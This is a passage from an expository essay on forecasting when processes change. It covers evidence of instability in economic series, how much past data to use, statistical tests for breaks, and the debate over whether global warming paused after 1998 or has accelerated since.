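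Official statistics can change in the same way when an agency revises a definition, as CSIS did with its terrorism data. A forecaster who knows the date and size of the revision can often adjust the earlier figures. Google's users could not do this because the company kept changing its search engine, with 86 changes reported in June and July 2012 alone.

### How common is instability?

Most systematic evidence comes from economics. In *Evidence on Structural Instability in Macroeconomic Time Series Relations*, Stock and Watson (1994) tested 76 monthly US series from 1959 to 1993, including production, employment, prices and interest rates, and all 5,700 ways of using one series to help forecast another. A test for a single break at an unknown date rejected stability in half of the individual series, compared with the 5 percent expected by chance. For the pairs, a test for gradual drift rejected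 stability in more than 70 percent of cases, compared with 10 percent expected by chance. The version published in 1996 also reports substantial instability.

The result depends on the test. The drift test rejected stability in only 20 percent of the individual series. After a correction for changes in the size of the errors, it rejected about as often as chance would predict. Tests that mainly detect shifts in level also rejected rarely, and Stock and Watson concluded that such shifts were "not a major feature" of their data. This is evidence against Clements and Hendry's emphasis on level shifts. The tests may have found few shifts partly because Stock and Watson converted most series into changes or growth rates, where a permanent jump in level appears as a single unusual month. But a lasting change in the growth rate would still appear as a shift, so the conversion does not fully explain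 the disagreement.

Finding instability did not usually help Stock and Watson to forecast. They compared 16 methods, and in 57 percent of the pairs of variables, the most accurate method either kept its coefficients fixed or estimated them from all the data so far. Two-variable models with drifting coefficients were best in only 10 percent. They guarded against some of the worst failures of the fixed models, but in most cases their extra random error seems to have cancelled out the benefit of adapting.

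Rossi goes further and argues that breaks in a model's coefficients are neither necessary nor sufficient for its forecasts to get worse. In the shop example, a change in the effect of the weather is a break, but it barely affects the forecasts while the weather stays close to normal. Rossi therefore recommends testing the forecasts instead of the coefficients.

Newer methods may forecast better when relationships change. *Origins and Nature of Macroeconomic Instability in Vector Autoregressions* (2025) assumes that a few underlying forces drive all the changes in a model's coefficients, so the model does not have to estimate each change separately. This approach forecast economic and financial data better than either fixed coefficients or the usual method of letting each coefficient drift.

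*High-Dimensional Change Point Analysis for Temporally Dependent Data* (2026), a close successor to the 1990s tests, examines whether the averages of 119 monthly US series, taken together, changed at some point between January 1960 and September 2025. Its six new tests find a change, while two older tests do not. Four of the new tests date the change to June 2020, during the pandemic, and the other two date it to April 2022. This is good evidence that something changed, but a forecaster cannot use it to identify which of the 119 series to distrust.

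Break tests can also give false alarms. Gupta and Seo (2025), in *Optimal break tests for large linear time series models*, show that uncorrected tests can reject stability at badly wrong rates in models with many terms. Their corrections could change the conclusion when they tested the relation between oil prices and economic output. A significant result at one date may also reflect a change at another, according to *Testing for multiple change-points in macroeconometrics* (2025), though it still cites evidence of changing relations in models of growth, output, exchange rates and unemployment. The exact share of unstable relations is therefore uncertain, but instability is common enough in economics that forecasters should not assume a relation is stable without checking.

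### What tends to survive a change

Physical constraints hold regardless of what people expect or measure. For example, a hospital cannot fill more beds than it has. But a constraint only limits the possible values, and forecasters usually need to estimate where within those limits the value will fall.

Past data are a better guide to quantities that change slowly. The number of 30-year-olds in a country ten years from now depends mostly on the number of 20-year-olds today, and otherwise on migration and deaths. A forecast of births over the same ten years is much less reliable, because the birth rate depends on behaviour that can change quickly, as it did in Britain after the introduction of oral contraception.

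Relations whose cause is understood also seem more likely to last, and British unemployment offers some support for this. In theory, unemployment should rise when the real interest rate (the interest rate minus inflation) exceeds economic growth, because borrowing then costs more than the economy is gaining. This relation fits British data from 1865 onwards fairly well. When the economy shrank by about 6 percent in 2008–2009, a model based only on growth predicted a large rise in unemployment, but unemployment rose only from 5.5 to 8 percent. The model that included the real interest rate did much better, because the Bank of England had cut rates sharply.

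But the same relation is also a counterexample. When the level of unemployment shifted in 1944–1949, forecasting from the latest value beat the models based on the relation. When it shifted again in 1975–1980, the models needed a correction for their most recent forecast error. The relation may well have been causal throughout, but unemployment also has other causes, and these changed.

Google Flu Trends had the same weakness. Illness still caused people to search for information about flu while the estimates were too high, but the number of other people searching had changed. Understanding one cause therefore does not make a forecast reliable, though it can suggest what else to monitor, such as interest rates when forecasting unemployment or changes to the search page when forecasting flu.

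## How far back should the data go?

How much pre-break data to keep depends on how far the process shifted, how noisy it is, and how many observations have arrived since the break.

### One shift in the average

Suppose the average of a series shifted by d, and the observations scatter independently around it with standard deviation s. The forecaster has n observations from after the shift and could add the last m from before it. In the average of all n + m observations, the older ones make up a share m/(n + m), so they pull the estimate away from the new level by that share of d. The mean squared error of the estimate is therefore

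(m·d / (n + m))² + s² / (n + m)

where the first term is the squared bias and the second is the variance. Without the older data, the error is s²/n. Comparing the two shows that the older data help only if

(d/s)² < 1/n + 1/m

The table gives the mean squared error for n = 10 and s = 1.

| Size of the shift | No old data | 5 old observations | 40 old observations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.100 | 0.071 | 0.046 |
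| 0.5 | 0.100 | 0.094 | 0.180 |
| 1 | 0.100 | 0.178 | 0.660 |

Adding forty old observations cuts the error by more than half when the shift is 0.2, but raises it by 80 percent when the shift is 0.5. Adding only five still lowers the error slightly at a shift of 0.5. Old data can reduce the error by at most s²/n, which is 0.1 here, but the error they add grows with the square of the shift.

Pesaran and Timmermann (2006), in *Selection of Estimation Window in the Presence of Breaks*, derive the best amount of old data to use in a regression with several variables. For a simple average, they find that old observations should make up a share s²/(2nd²) of the window. With a shift of 0.5, this is 20 percent, or two or three old observations, and the error falls to 0.090. With a shift of 0.2, the formula gives more than 1, so the forecaster should use all the old data. The best share is also larger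 if the noise increased at the break, because each old observation is then more precise than a new one.

The forecaster doesn't know d, the true shift, and can only estimate it by subtracting the old average from the new one. The squared standard error of that estimate is also s² × (1/n + 1/m), so adding the old data helps only when the true shift is smaller than one standard error. With 10 new observations and 40 old ones, that limit is 0.35s, and a forecaster has little chance of detecting a shift that small. If the data show a clear shift, it is probably too large for the old observations to get full weight.

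Old observations can still count in part. With a shift of 0.5, giving each of the forty old observations one eleventh of the weight of a new one lowers the error to 0.073, which is better than any window that weights all observations equally. Finding this weight also requires knowing d, but the lower error explains why several practical methods reduce the weight of old data instead of cutting them off.

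### Drift

Under drift there is no date at which the old data stop applying. Suppose the level of a series moves by a random step each period, and let r be the variance of these steps divided by the variance of the noise. A forecaster can update the estimate of the level after each observation:

new estimate = old estimate + K × (latest observation − old estimate)

K is the weight on the newest observation. Each earlier observation gets 1 − K times the weight of the one after it.

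To find the best K, measure all variances in units of the noise variance, and let P be the error variance of the estimate just before a new observation arrives. The observation has a variance of 1, so the best weight on it is P/(P + 1). The error variance after the update happens to be the same number, K. The next random step then adds r, so P = K + r. Substituting this into K = P/(P + 1) gives K² + rK − r = 0, and the solution is

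K = (−r + √(r² + 4r)) / 2

| r | Weight on the newest observation | Weight on the ten newest | Equivalent number of observations from a stable process |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.10 | 63% | 10.5 |
| 0.1 | 0.27 | 96% | 3.7 |
| 1 | 0.62 | over 99.9% | 1.6 |

K is also the error variance, so no amount of history can reduce that variance below K. When r is 1, the steps are as large as the noise, and an observation from five periods before the latest gets a weight of about half a percent. A forecaster with a thousand observations of this process knows the current level no better than someone with one or two observations of a stable process.

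If all observations in the window count equally, a longer history can make the estimate much worse. When r is 0.01, the best rolling window has about 17 observations and an error variance of 0.11, close to the lower bound of 0.095. With 100 observations, the error variance rises to 0.34.

### Searching for the best window

In practice the forecaster rarely knows the date of a break, its size, or the speed of drift. Pesaran and Timmermann propose cross-validation, which compares possible start dates by how well they would have worked recently:

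1. Set aside the last part of the record, for example the last quarter, for scoring.
2. Choose a start date, and forecast each observation in the scoring period using only the data between the start date and that observation.
3. Average the squared errors.
4. Repeat this for every possible start date, and make the real forecast from the start date with the smallest average error.

A short scoring period makes the ranking of windows noisy, while a long one favours windows that worked well some time ago. Each window also needs enough data to estimate the model, with a suggested minimum of two or three observations per unknown parameter.

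Pesaran and Timmermann tested this method against two simpler ones. The first estimates the date of the break and drops all earlier data, while the second takes the plain average of forecasts from every possible start date. For each type of break, they simulated 5,000 series of 100 observations. In the table, a small break raises the effect of one variable on another by half, and a large break doubles it. The table shows each method's mean squared forecast error divided by the error from using all the data, so values below 1 are improvements.

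| What changed, and when | Drop data before the estimated break | Cross-validation | Average over start dates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1.02 | 1.03 | 1.03 |
| Small break after observation 50 | 0.86 | 0.83 | 0.83 |
| Small break after observation 75 | 0.86 | 0.83 | 0.79 |
| Large break after observation 50 | 0.49 | 0.49 | 0.55 |
| Large break after observation 75 | 0.40 | 0.56 | 0.56 |
| Noise four times as large after observation 75 | 1.21 | 1.03 | 1.04 |

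When nothing has changed, all three methods raise the error by only 2 or 3 percent. After a large break, which is easy to date, dropping the old data works best or nearly best. After a small break, the estimated date is often wrong, and the methods that do not need a date do better. If only the noise has changed, the old data are still valid, and dropping them raises the error by 21 percent.

Cross-validation does poorly after a large, late break because every window it can select includes some data from before the break. It needed 25 observations for scoring and at least 10 for estimation, so the window could not start later than observation 65.

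They also tried to calculate the best share of old data directly, using estimates of the break's date and size. This usually gave slightly larger errors than dropping the old data, because mistakes in those estimates carried over into the choice of window. Their theory shows that some old data should normally help, but a forecaster who has to estimate the break often can't get this benefit.

### Averaging over windows and down-weighting

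*Forecasting Random Walks Under Drift Instability* (Pesaran and Pick, 2008) studies averaging forecasts made from windows of different lengths. For the series 10, 10, 10, 20, 20, the averages of the last one, two, three, four and five observations are 20, 20, 16.7, 15 and 14. The mean of these five forecasts is 17.1, which is nearer to the new level of 20 than the full-series average of 14. The newest observation appears in all five windows and the oldest in only one, so the method gives less weight to old data without the forecaster having to identify when the level changed.

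Their formulas show how much bias averaging over windows of every length removes in a long series with one break. If the break came halfway through, the average of all the data misses the new level by 50 percent of the shift, while averaging over windows misses it by 15 percent. If only the last tenth of the data come from after the break, the figures are 90 and 67 percent. But averaging over windows also roughly doubles the variance of the estimate, so it is somewhat less accurate than the average of all the data if there was no break or only a tiny one.

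Exponential down-weighting multiplies an observation's weight by a factor γ for each period that passes. If γ is 0.95, an observation has 60 percent of the newest one's weight after 10 periods and 8 percent after 50. This is the updating rule from the drift model, with γ = 1 − K, so a γ of 0.95 is ideal if the typical random step is about 5 percent of the standard deviation of the noise. If the level is constant, the estimate never becomes more precise than an average of 39 observations, however long the record. With a γ of 0.98, the limit is 99 observations.

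The results depend heavily on γ, more than window averaging does on the length of its shortest window. Pesaran and Pick therefore also average the forecasts from many values of γ.

They tested these methods on monthly consumer price inflation in 21 countries, using data from January 1985 to October 2007. The benchmark was the simple average of the last eight years. They made 177 one-month-ahead forecasts for each country with each method, starting in February 1993. The methods' typical error was smaller than the benchmark's in 86 percent of cases. The benchmark was significantly worse in 43 percent of cases and significantly better in none.

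Most of the gains were modest. In Canada and Spain, the new methods reduced the typical error by no more than about 2 percent. Down-weighting with a γ of 0.95 increased the typical error by 1.4 percent in Denmark but reduced it by 24 percent in Iceland, where the eight-year average was too high or too low for long stretches. These results support adapting rather than using a fixed eight-year window, but they don't show how an expanding window would have done.

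### Just after a break

Hännikäinen (2016), in *Selection of an estimation window in the presence of data revisions*, found that an expanding window is often the best choice just after a break, even though it may seem better to shorten the window right away.

He simulated a break at the end of a record of 50, 100 or 150 observations and forecast the next ten periods, repeating each case 10,000 times. He compared the expanding window with rolling windows of 20 and 40 observations, two versions of exponential down-weighting, and window averaging. The expanding window was the most accurate of the six methods in 107 of 216 combinations of break, record length and type of data. But in a third of these combinations, either nothing changed or only the noise did, which favours a long window. The count therefore overstates how well the expanding window copes with changes in level or in the relations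 between variables.

A long window can forecast well even just after a break, because a short window still consists mostly of old data at that point. Five periods after the break, a rolling window of 20 observations has 15 old ones, and an expanding window of 100 has 95. If the average shifted by a third of the noise's standard deviation, the squared bias is 0.06 for the short window and 0.10 for the long one, in units of the noise variance. But the short window has a variance of 0.05 and the long one only 0.01, so their total errors are almost the same, at about 0.11. For a smaller shift, the long window has the lower error. If the shift is as large as the noise's standard deviation, the short window's error is much lower, at 0.61 compared with 0.91.

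The simulations followed the same pattern. When Hännikäinen greatly changed how strongly each value depends on the previous one, which also moved the long-run average substantially, the best alternative had errors up to 18 percent smaller than the expanding window's. He considers changes that large unlikely in practice. The expanding window's advantage also faded when he extended the forecasts from ten periods to twenty, and exponential down-weighting and window averaging were then more accurate in most cases.

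American inflation fell sharply in the early 1980s. Hännikäinen found that, for the ten quarters from spring 1982, every other method had errors 7.5 to 53 percent larger than the expanding window's. One reason may be that his data began in 1965, so the expanding window included some years of moderate inflation before the 1970s surge. Pesaran and Timmermann point out that early data can be more useful than recent data if a process returns to an earlier state.

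This evidence comes from a single episode, and the result also depended on the model. When he modelled changes in inflation instead of its level, the expanding window's errors fell by 7 to 19 percent, and several other methods matched or beat it. In this case, using a model that could follow the new level improved the forecasts without changing the window. For economic growth in the ten quarters after the 2008 financial crisis, the expanding window and window averaging were the two best methods.

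A forecaster could also use the full record until a statistical test signals a break. Eklund, Kapetanios and Price (2013), in *Robust forecast methods and monitoring during structural change*, designed a gradual version of this approach. The forecaster tests for a break every period. Shortly after a signal, the forecaster mixes in a second forecast based only on data from after the signal, and raises its weight in equal steps from zero to one. In simulations and on a large number of British and American economic series, this brought only small improvements. No method was best in every case, but averaging forecasts from different data windows was sometimes the best and lost little accuracy when there was no break.

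### Windows that adapt

The best window length may change over time. *Rolling Window Selection for Out-of-Sample Forecasting with Time-Varying Parameters* (Inoue, Jin and Rossi, 2014) develops a rule for choosing the window when relations change smoothly. If a relation changes steadily over a record of T observations, the bias from a window of R observations is roughly proportional to R/T, and the variance is proportional to 1/R. The sum of squared bias and variance is smallest when R is proportional to T^(2/3). If the record is eight times as long and the total change over it is the same, the best window is therefore only four times as long.

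This does not give an actual number, because the constant of proportionality depends on how fast the relation is changing. Their procedure finds the window in the following way:

1. Test whether the relation is constant, and use all the data if the test does not reject this.
2. Otherwise, take a fairly long window and fit a model that lets the relation change along a straight line. Use the end of the line to estimate the relation today.
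3. Make ordinary forecasts from many rolling windows, and choose the window whose forecast is closest to the one from step 2. With 200 observations, the simplest version tries windows of about 51 to 137.

The forecast from step 2 has little bias but a lot of random error. In simulations it was sometimes the best forecast by itself, but its performance varied with the type of change and it tended to do badly two periods ahead.

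Inoue and colleagues used the rule to forecast American economic growth and inflation from 1984 to 2014. It often forecast growth better than a fixed ten-year window did, reducing the typical error by 1.3 to 7.7 percent. It hardly helped with inflation, especially at short horizons. This may be because, in their tests, the relations used to forecast growth appeared to be changing while those for inflation looked stable. The rule did less well during the 2007–2009 recession, possibly because of a single outlier.

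*Rolling Window Selection in FAR Models with Structural Instabilities* (Djogbenou, 2026) extends the rule to forecasts that first summarise many series in a few common factors. The forecaster has to estimate these factors from the same window, which adds another source of error. In simulations, the extended rule substantially reduced mean squared error.

*Adaptive Window Selection for Financial Risk Forecasting* describes a method that looks for the longest window still compatible with the most recent data. It does not assume that change is smooth. To estimate an average, the method compares the average of a long window with the average of every shorter one. If the long window's average is too far from even one of them, the method rejects that window and tries a shorter one.

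The method estimates how much the short window's average could vary by chance by drawing many random samples, with replacement, from that window's observations and calculating the average of each. It rejects the long window if the squared gap is larger than 90 percent of the squared gaps produced by this resampling.

Each simulation had 2,000 observations, and forecasting began at observation 501. Each forecast estimated the value that the next observation had a 5 percent chance of exceeding, a common measure of financial risk. The table shows mean squared errors.

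| How the average moved | Adaptive window | Last 250 | Last 500 | All data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One jump | 0.019 | 0.028 | 0.050 | 0.125 |
| Two jumps | 0.059 | 0.156 | 0.303 | 0.503 |
| A smooth wave | 0.034 | 0.086 | 0.329 | 1.213 |
| Random drift | 0.028 | 0.028 | 0.040 | 0.108 |

The adaptive window was much better after jumps because it could shorten soon after a jump and then grow again. Under random drift it only matched the 250-observation window, and in a second type of drift it was slightly worse (0.018 against 0.016). But 250 observations was the shortest fixed window tested, and it is quite long. For drift at the speed in the last row, a rolling window of about 40 observations would be best for estimating an average. Estimating a rare value takes more data, but a fixed window shorter than 250 might still have beaten both the adaptive window and the 250-observation one.

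The adaptive method's risk forecasts had the best average score on daily losses of the S&P 500 share index from the end of 2006 to October 2025. The score was 4 percent better than with a 250-day window and 7 percent better than with the full history. But an earlier adaptive method, with a threshold fixed in advance, did better in 2008 and during the pandemic, and a fixed 750-day window did slightly better during the turmoil over American tariffs in 2025.

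### When there is little history to use

All these methods select or reweight data from one record, so they can't help much if that record is short, as it often is for a new disease or technology. A forecaster can then borrow information from other series. Sprangers and colleagues, who simulated the effects of breaks, also tested whether artificial series can replace missing history.

One study compared a neural network trained on artificial series with the same network trained only on real ones, using data from the M4 forecasting competition. With only a few dozen real observations per series, the network trained on artificial data had errors up to 34 percent smaller, but with the full history it was worse for every type of data, from hourly to yearly. The study tested three ways of predicting how much history the network trained on real data needs to do better, based on the number of observations,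 the number of seasonal cycles and the length of the forecast, and none of them worked. A conventional statistical method was more accurate than both networks in nine out of ten comparisons.

Borrowed data, like old data, reduce random error but add bias. For hourly series, the network trained on artificial data did badly even when there was little real history. The artificial series had no daily cycle, and adding one reduced the errors by 43 to 63 percent.

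## How can a real change be told from chance?

Which past data to use depends on whether the process has changed, but random variation often looks like change. Break tests check for a change by measuring how much better a model fits when it allows for one, then comparing that improvement with what chance alone would usually produce.

### When the date is known in advance

The Chow test, named after the economist Gregory Chow, suits a date that comes from outside the data, such as the day an agency changed a definition. It has three steps:

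1. Fit one line (or one average) to the whole record and add up the squared errors. Call the total S₁.
2. Fit separate lines before and after the date and add up their squared errors. Call this total S₂.
3. Calculate F = ((S₁ − S₂)/k) / (S₂/(n − m)), where k is the number of parameters that may change, n the number of observations and m the number of parameters in the model with the break.

Separate lines fitted before and after a suspected change always fit the data at least as well as a single line, so a fall in the errors doesn't by itself show that the change is real. The F statistic compares the size of that fall with the noise that remains.

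The invented incident series had counts of 10, 12, 9, 11 and 10 before its extreme year and 14, 16, 15 and 17 after it. The squared errors for these nine years total 68 with a single average and 10.2 with a separate average for each period. F is 57.8/(10.2/7), or about 40. If the level had not changed and the noise was normal and independent, F would exceed 5.6 only 5 percent of the time. This is strong evidence that the ordinary level changed. In a long record, the 5 percent threshold for one parameter is 3.84.

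### When the data suggest the date

That threshold no longer applies if the analyst chooses the date to test by finding where the change looks largest on a chart. Rahmstorf, Foster and Cahill (2017), in *Global temperature evolution*, compare this to testing whether two dice are loaded. A double one on the only roll is some evidence, since fair dice produce it once in 36 rolls on average. But someone who keeps rolling until a double one appears has learned nothing, and fair dice have about an even chance of producing it within 25 rolls.

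The Quandt-Andrews test allows for the search. The analyst calculates the Chow statistic at every possible date, takes the largest value, and compares it with a threshold for the largest of many values. The search normally leaves out the first and last 15 percent of the record, where one of the two lines would rest on very few observations. Andrews (2003), in *Tests for Parameter Instability and Structural Change with Unknown Change Point*, gives corrected thresholds, which rise as the search widens. These are the 5 percent thresholds for one parameter:

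| Dates searched | Threshold |
|---|---|
| One fixed date | 3.84 |
| Middle 20 percent of the record | 6.40 |
| Middle 70 percent | 8.68 |
| Middle 90 percent | 9.71 |

Suppose a record has 100 observations, and the average of the second half is higher than that of the first by half the standard deviation of the noise. The statistic is 0.5²/(1/50 + 1/50) = 6.25, which is above the usual 5 percent cutoff of 3.84. The break is significant if the analyst had a reason to test the midpoint before seeing the data, but not if the analyst found the midpoint by searching the data for a break. An analyst who searches the middle 70 percent of a long, stable record and still uses 3.84 will find a false break about 40 percent of the time.

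Even the corrected thresholds can be too low. *Structural Breaks*, a set of lecture slides by the economist Bruce Hansen (2012), tests an equation for forecasting American economic growth, with seven parameters and quarterly data from 1960 to 2011. The largest statistic was 27, just above the 1 percent threshold of 26.72. But when Hansen simulated the threshold for this dataset, chance produced a statistic that large 10.6 percent of the time. He warns that the standard test rejects stability far too often in small samples. A fall in the variance of the equation's errors, from 14.8 to 4.9 around 1983, near the start of the Great Moderation, remained significant under the same check.

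The date of a weak break is also uncertain. For the growth equation, one method gave a 90 percent interval of 1979 to 1982 for the break date, and another gave 1981 to 2011.

### Several breaks, and recent ones

A record may contain more than one break. Jushan Bai and Pierre Perron's method looks for the set of break dates that gives the smallest total squared error. With 100 observations and three breaks there are about 157,000 possible sets, and the number grows quickly with each added break. But all these sets are made from the same 5,000 or so possible segments, so the method calculates the error of each segment once and then finds the best combination. Since more breaks always improve the fit, the analyst adds one only if a test supports it. A faster version finds one break, splits the record there, and tests each part again. A forecaster who needs only the latest break can keep testing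 the part after the last split.

The latest break matters most for a forecast and is the hardest to detect. With 50 years of data, a search that leaves out the last 15 percent cannot find a break in the last seven years. Searching closer to the end would not help much, because a few observations are not enough to estimate the new level or growth rate precisely. For a straight line fitted to N yearly values with noise of standard deviation σ, the variance of the slope is 12σ²/(N(N² − 1)). Global temperature varies around its trend by about 0.1 °C from year to year, so the standard error of a warming rate estimated from 20 years of data is 0.04 °C per decade. It rises to 0.11 with 10 years and 0.32 with five. The five-year error is larger than the warming rate, which was a little under 0.2 °C per decade from the 1970s.

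Hansen describes a test, also by Andrews, for changes at the end of a record. It measures how badly the last few observations fit the model, then checks how often earlier stretches of the same length fitted as badly. The test avoids the usual assumption that the recent stretch is long, but having few recent observations still limits its power, which is the chance that it detects a change of a given size.

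### The supposed pause after 1998

In the early 2010s many people thought that global warming had paused, and they usually dated the start of the pause to 1998 or 2001. The year 1998 was unusually hot because of a strong El Niño, a natural warming of the tropical Pacific that temporarily raises the global temperature.

Starting a trend in such a year makes it flatter. If the first of N yearly values is too high by a, the fitted slope falls by 6a/(N(N + 1)) a year. Suppose the world warmed at a steady 0.18 °C per decade, with no noise except an El Niño that added 0.2 °C in 1998. The fitted trends, in °C per decade, would be:

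| First year | Trend to 2012 | Trend to 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| 1996 | 0.15 | 0.17 |
| 1998 | 0.13 | 0.17 |
| 2000 | 0.18 | 0.18 |

One hot year lowers the 1998–2012 warming trend by over a quarter, though the underlying rate never changed. Starting the trend two years earlier or later reduces or removes the effect, as does waiting for more data.

Real records also contain cool years and other noise, so short trends vary more than this. Rahmstorf and his co-authors compared two datasets as they stood in 2017. NASA's showed warming of 0.10 °C per decade for 2000–2012 and 0.07 for 2001–2014. The British HadCRUT4 dataset, which left out much of the fast-warming Arctic, showed 0.06 and 0.03. The rate before 2000 was 0.17 or 0.18 in both datasets.

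To see whether chance could explain the slow periods, they simulated 10,000 records for each case, with the earlier trend and noise continuing unchanged. If 2001–2014 had been picked at random, a trend as low as the one in HadCRUT4 would have had a less than 2 percent chance of occurring. But people had picked that period because its trend was low. In 31 percent of the simulated records, at least one 14-year period warmed as slowly. For NASA's data, the figure was 73 percent for 2001–2014 and 96 percent for 2000–2012, so a period as slow as 2000–2012 was to be expected even if the trend had not changed.

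Some analyses also exaggerated the slowdown by fitting two lines that did not meet, which allows a sudden jump in temperature as well as a new rate of warming. Even with the jump allowed and no correction for choosing the date, a Chow test for a change in 2001 did not reach the 95 percent level in HadCRUT4. When Rahmstorf and colleagues required the lines to meet, none of five datasets reached 80 percent.

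Cahill, Rahmstorf and Parnell (2015), in *Change points of global temperature*, estimated the number and dates of the changes from the data. They required the trend lines to meet at each change because the oceans and the rest of the climate system warm too slowly for the average temperature to jump. In four datasets up to 2014, they found changes in the warming rate around 1912, 1940 and 1970, and none after that.

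They also checked whether their method could have found a pause. They made 100 artificial records in which warming stopped completely in 1998, and the method detected a change after that year in 92 of them. Their result is therefore good evidence against a complete halt, but weaker evidence against a modest slowdown, which the method would have missed more often.

### Has warming accelerated?

The record heat of 2023 prompted debate about whether global warming had sped up. Beaulieu, Gallagher and colleagues (2024), in *A recent surge in global warming is not detectable yet*, tested four datasets up to 2023 and found no change in the rate of warming after the 1970s.

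In the newer British dataset, HadCRUT5, the strongest candidate for a change in the warming rate was 2012. The rate was 0.19 °C per decade up to that year and 0.29 afterwards, an increase of 53 percent. The difference divided by its standard error is 1.53. The threshold is 2.01 if the date was fixed in advance and 3.11 if it was found by searching the data (roughly the square roots of the thresholds for F). The result is therefore too small even for the lower threshold. The recent rate would have had to be 0.39 °C per decade, more than double the earlier one, to reach the higher threshold.

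They then calculated how large an increase would have to be for the test to detect it:

| First year of faster warming | Increase needed with data to 2024 | With data to 2040 |
|---|---|---|
| 1990 | 67% | 55% |
| 2008 | 75% | 39% |
| 2010 | 84% | 39% |

For an increase that began in 2015, the figure with data to 2024 is 133 percent. If the faster warming began in 1990 instead, there are many years of data after the change, but the old rate is uncertain because a record that starts in 1970 has only 20 years before the change.

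One very hot year is not enough to establish a new trend. The temperature in 2023 was above the 99th percentile of what the old trend predicted, yet the test found no break in the trend. The model also has to account for the tendency of warm years to follow warm years, because related years provide less evidence than the same number of independent ones. When Beaulieu and colleagues deliberately left this out, they found several spurious changes, including an acceleration in 2012.

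### Removing known noise

The test compares a change with the noise, so an analyst can detect a smaller change by explaining some of the noise. Beaulieu and her co-authors noted that including El Niño in the model would make changes detectable sooner. In their example, the 53 percent increase would have passed the threshold only if the standard error had been about half as large.

Foster and Rahmstorf, in *Global Warming Has Accelerated Significantly* (2026), took this approach. Their model is

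temperature = slow trend + effect of volcanoes + effect of El Niño + effect of the sun + remaining noise

They measured the three natural influences with records of volcanic particles in the atmosphere, Pacific sea temperatures and sunspots. They first smoothed the temperature record over about 20 years and estimated how the deviations from the smooth curve varied with each influence, allowing for a delay of some months. They then subtracted these effects, smoothed the result again and repeated the cycle until the estimates settled.

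On the unadjusted data, they got the same result as Beaulieu's team even after adding 2024. On the adjusted data, the same kind of test found a change in 2013 or 2014 with over 99 percent confidence in all five datasets. The adjustment removed the warming from El Niño and an active sun, which lowered the temperature for 2024, so heat from these sources does not explain the result. Without 2023 and 2024, however, only two of the five datasets reached 95 percent confidence.

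The size of the acceleration is less certain than its existence. A model with a single break in the trend gives a recent rate between 0.34 and 0.42 °C per decade, depending on the dataset. A smooth curve that lets warming speed up gradually gives only 0.25 to 0.29, though it also rejects a constant rate with over 98 percent confidence. Foster and Rahmstorf prefer the break model for estimating the current rate because it agrees better with straight lines fitted to ten-year stretches. But choosing the break date that gives the largest apparent change tends to exaggerate the change.

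The main objection is that the adjustment is an estimate. Lenssen (2026), in *How robust is our accelerometer?*, considers the methods generally sound, but points out that the tests treat the adjusted temperatures as exact. Some natural variability remains in them, and if that variability warmed the last decade, the test would count the warming as part of the trend. Foster and Rahmstorf acknowledge that they may not have fully removed the effect of El Niño from 2023 and 2024. They also cite a 2022 study by Richardson, who found significant acceleration in four of five adjusted datasets up to 2020 but thought the finding premature because, judging from climate models, the usual margins of error seemed too small. He expected robust detection to become possible only from about 2026.

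An analyst could also try adjustments until one produced a significant result, which would be another hidden search. That is unlikely to explain the result here, because Foster and Rahmstorf published the basic method in 2011, before the supposed change, and at that time it showed no acceleration.

Evidence from outside the temperature record also supports an acceleration. A scientist quoted by the Science Media Centre in 2024 pointed out that satellite and ocean measurements already showed the Earth's heating rate rising, and that these measurements vary less from year to year than surface temperature. Scientists had also expected some acceleration based on climate models. In the simulations Lenssen examined, the average warming rate rose from 0.18 °C per decade in 2000–2012 to 0.30 °C per decade in 2013–2025, although the ranges for the two periods overlapped considerably.

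In 2026 most estimates of the current warming rate were above the old rate. Carbon Brief's *Pace of global warming has nearly doubled since 2015, study says* cites two estimates of 0.27 °C per decade, one from the climate scientist James Hansen for the years after 2010 and one from an annual scientific report for 2015–2024. Live Science's *The warming trend nearly doubled after 2014* reports that Robert Lund, a statistician on Beaulieu's team, was still unsure that warming had accelerated. Another scientist quoted there thought that the acceleration was widely accepted but that nobody knew how much of the last decade's extra warming was natural. An acceleration therefore seems likely, but a rate near 0.27 °C per decade is easier to defend than one near 0.4.

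The newest data need the same care as 1998, because a hot final year steepens a trend by as much as a hot first year flattens it. Berkeley Earth's *Global Temperature Report for 2025* put that year 1.44 °C above the 1850–1900 average, despite a weak La Niña, the counterpart of El Niño that usually cools the planet slightly. A strong El Niño then developed in 2026, and James Hansen's group expected by June that the year would be the hottest on record, according to Columbia University's *Global Temperature*. If El Niño added 0.2 °C in 2026, it would raise the fitted trend for 2013–2026 by about 0.06 °C per decade.

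Even a confirmed break would not show how long the new rate will last. Foster and Rahmstorf calculated that the long-term trend would pass 1.5 °C before 2030. In a comment on Lenssen's article, Foster later stressed that this holds only if warming continues at the last decade's pace, and that whether it does depends partly on why that decade warmed so fast. The leading explanation is that countries cut air pollution, including sulphur particles that reflect sunlight. Such cuts remove a cooling effect, but this source of extra warming could fade once little pollution is left to cut.

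### When a test finds no break

Cahill's team and Beaulieu's team both reported finding no recent change, but Cahill's result is more informative. Cahill's method would have detected a complete halt in warming about nine times out of ten, while Beaulieu's had little chance of detecting the acceleration that her team's own best estimate suggested. If the rate had risen by 53 percent after 2012, the test statistic for that date would have varied around 1.53 with a standard deviation of about 1, so it would have passed the threshold of 3.11 only about 6 percent of the time. Searching other dates would have raised the chance only a little. The test would therefore nearly always find no change, whether or not warming had sped up by that much. Beaulieu and her co-authors acknowledged this and wrote that it would be naive to conclude that no surge had occurred.

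The same problem affects short records, rare events and recent breaks in general. It affects, for example, the question of whether several decades without a great war mean that such wars have become less likely. Before relying on a result of "no break", a forecaster can calculate the smallest change the test would probably have detected and check whether a smaller one would matter for the forecast. In Beaulieu's data, the old rate and the best estimate of the new one lead to temperatures 0.2 °C apart after 20 years. If that difference would change a decision, the forecaster should make a forecast at each rate, because the test gives little reason to rule out either.

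## What should be done with an extreme observation?

A break test needs several observations after a change, but a forecaster who has just recorded an extreme value must decide how to treat it before the next forecast. The table applies six common treatments to the invented incident series 10, 12, 9, 11, 10, 90, 14, 16, 15, 17, on the simplifying assumption that the ordinary level did not change.

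| Treatment of the 90 | Forecast | Assumption |
|---|---|---|
| Keep it | 20.4 | It came from the same process as the other counts and is just as informative |
| Delete it | 12.7 | It contains no information about future years |
| Give it a dummy variable | 12.7 | Something affected that year and no other |
| Cap it at 17, the next-highest count | 13.1 | The year was high, but it doesn't matter how high |
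| Down-weight it with Huber's loss | 13.2 | The further a count is from the rest, the less weight it should have |
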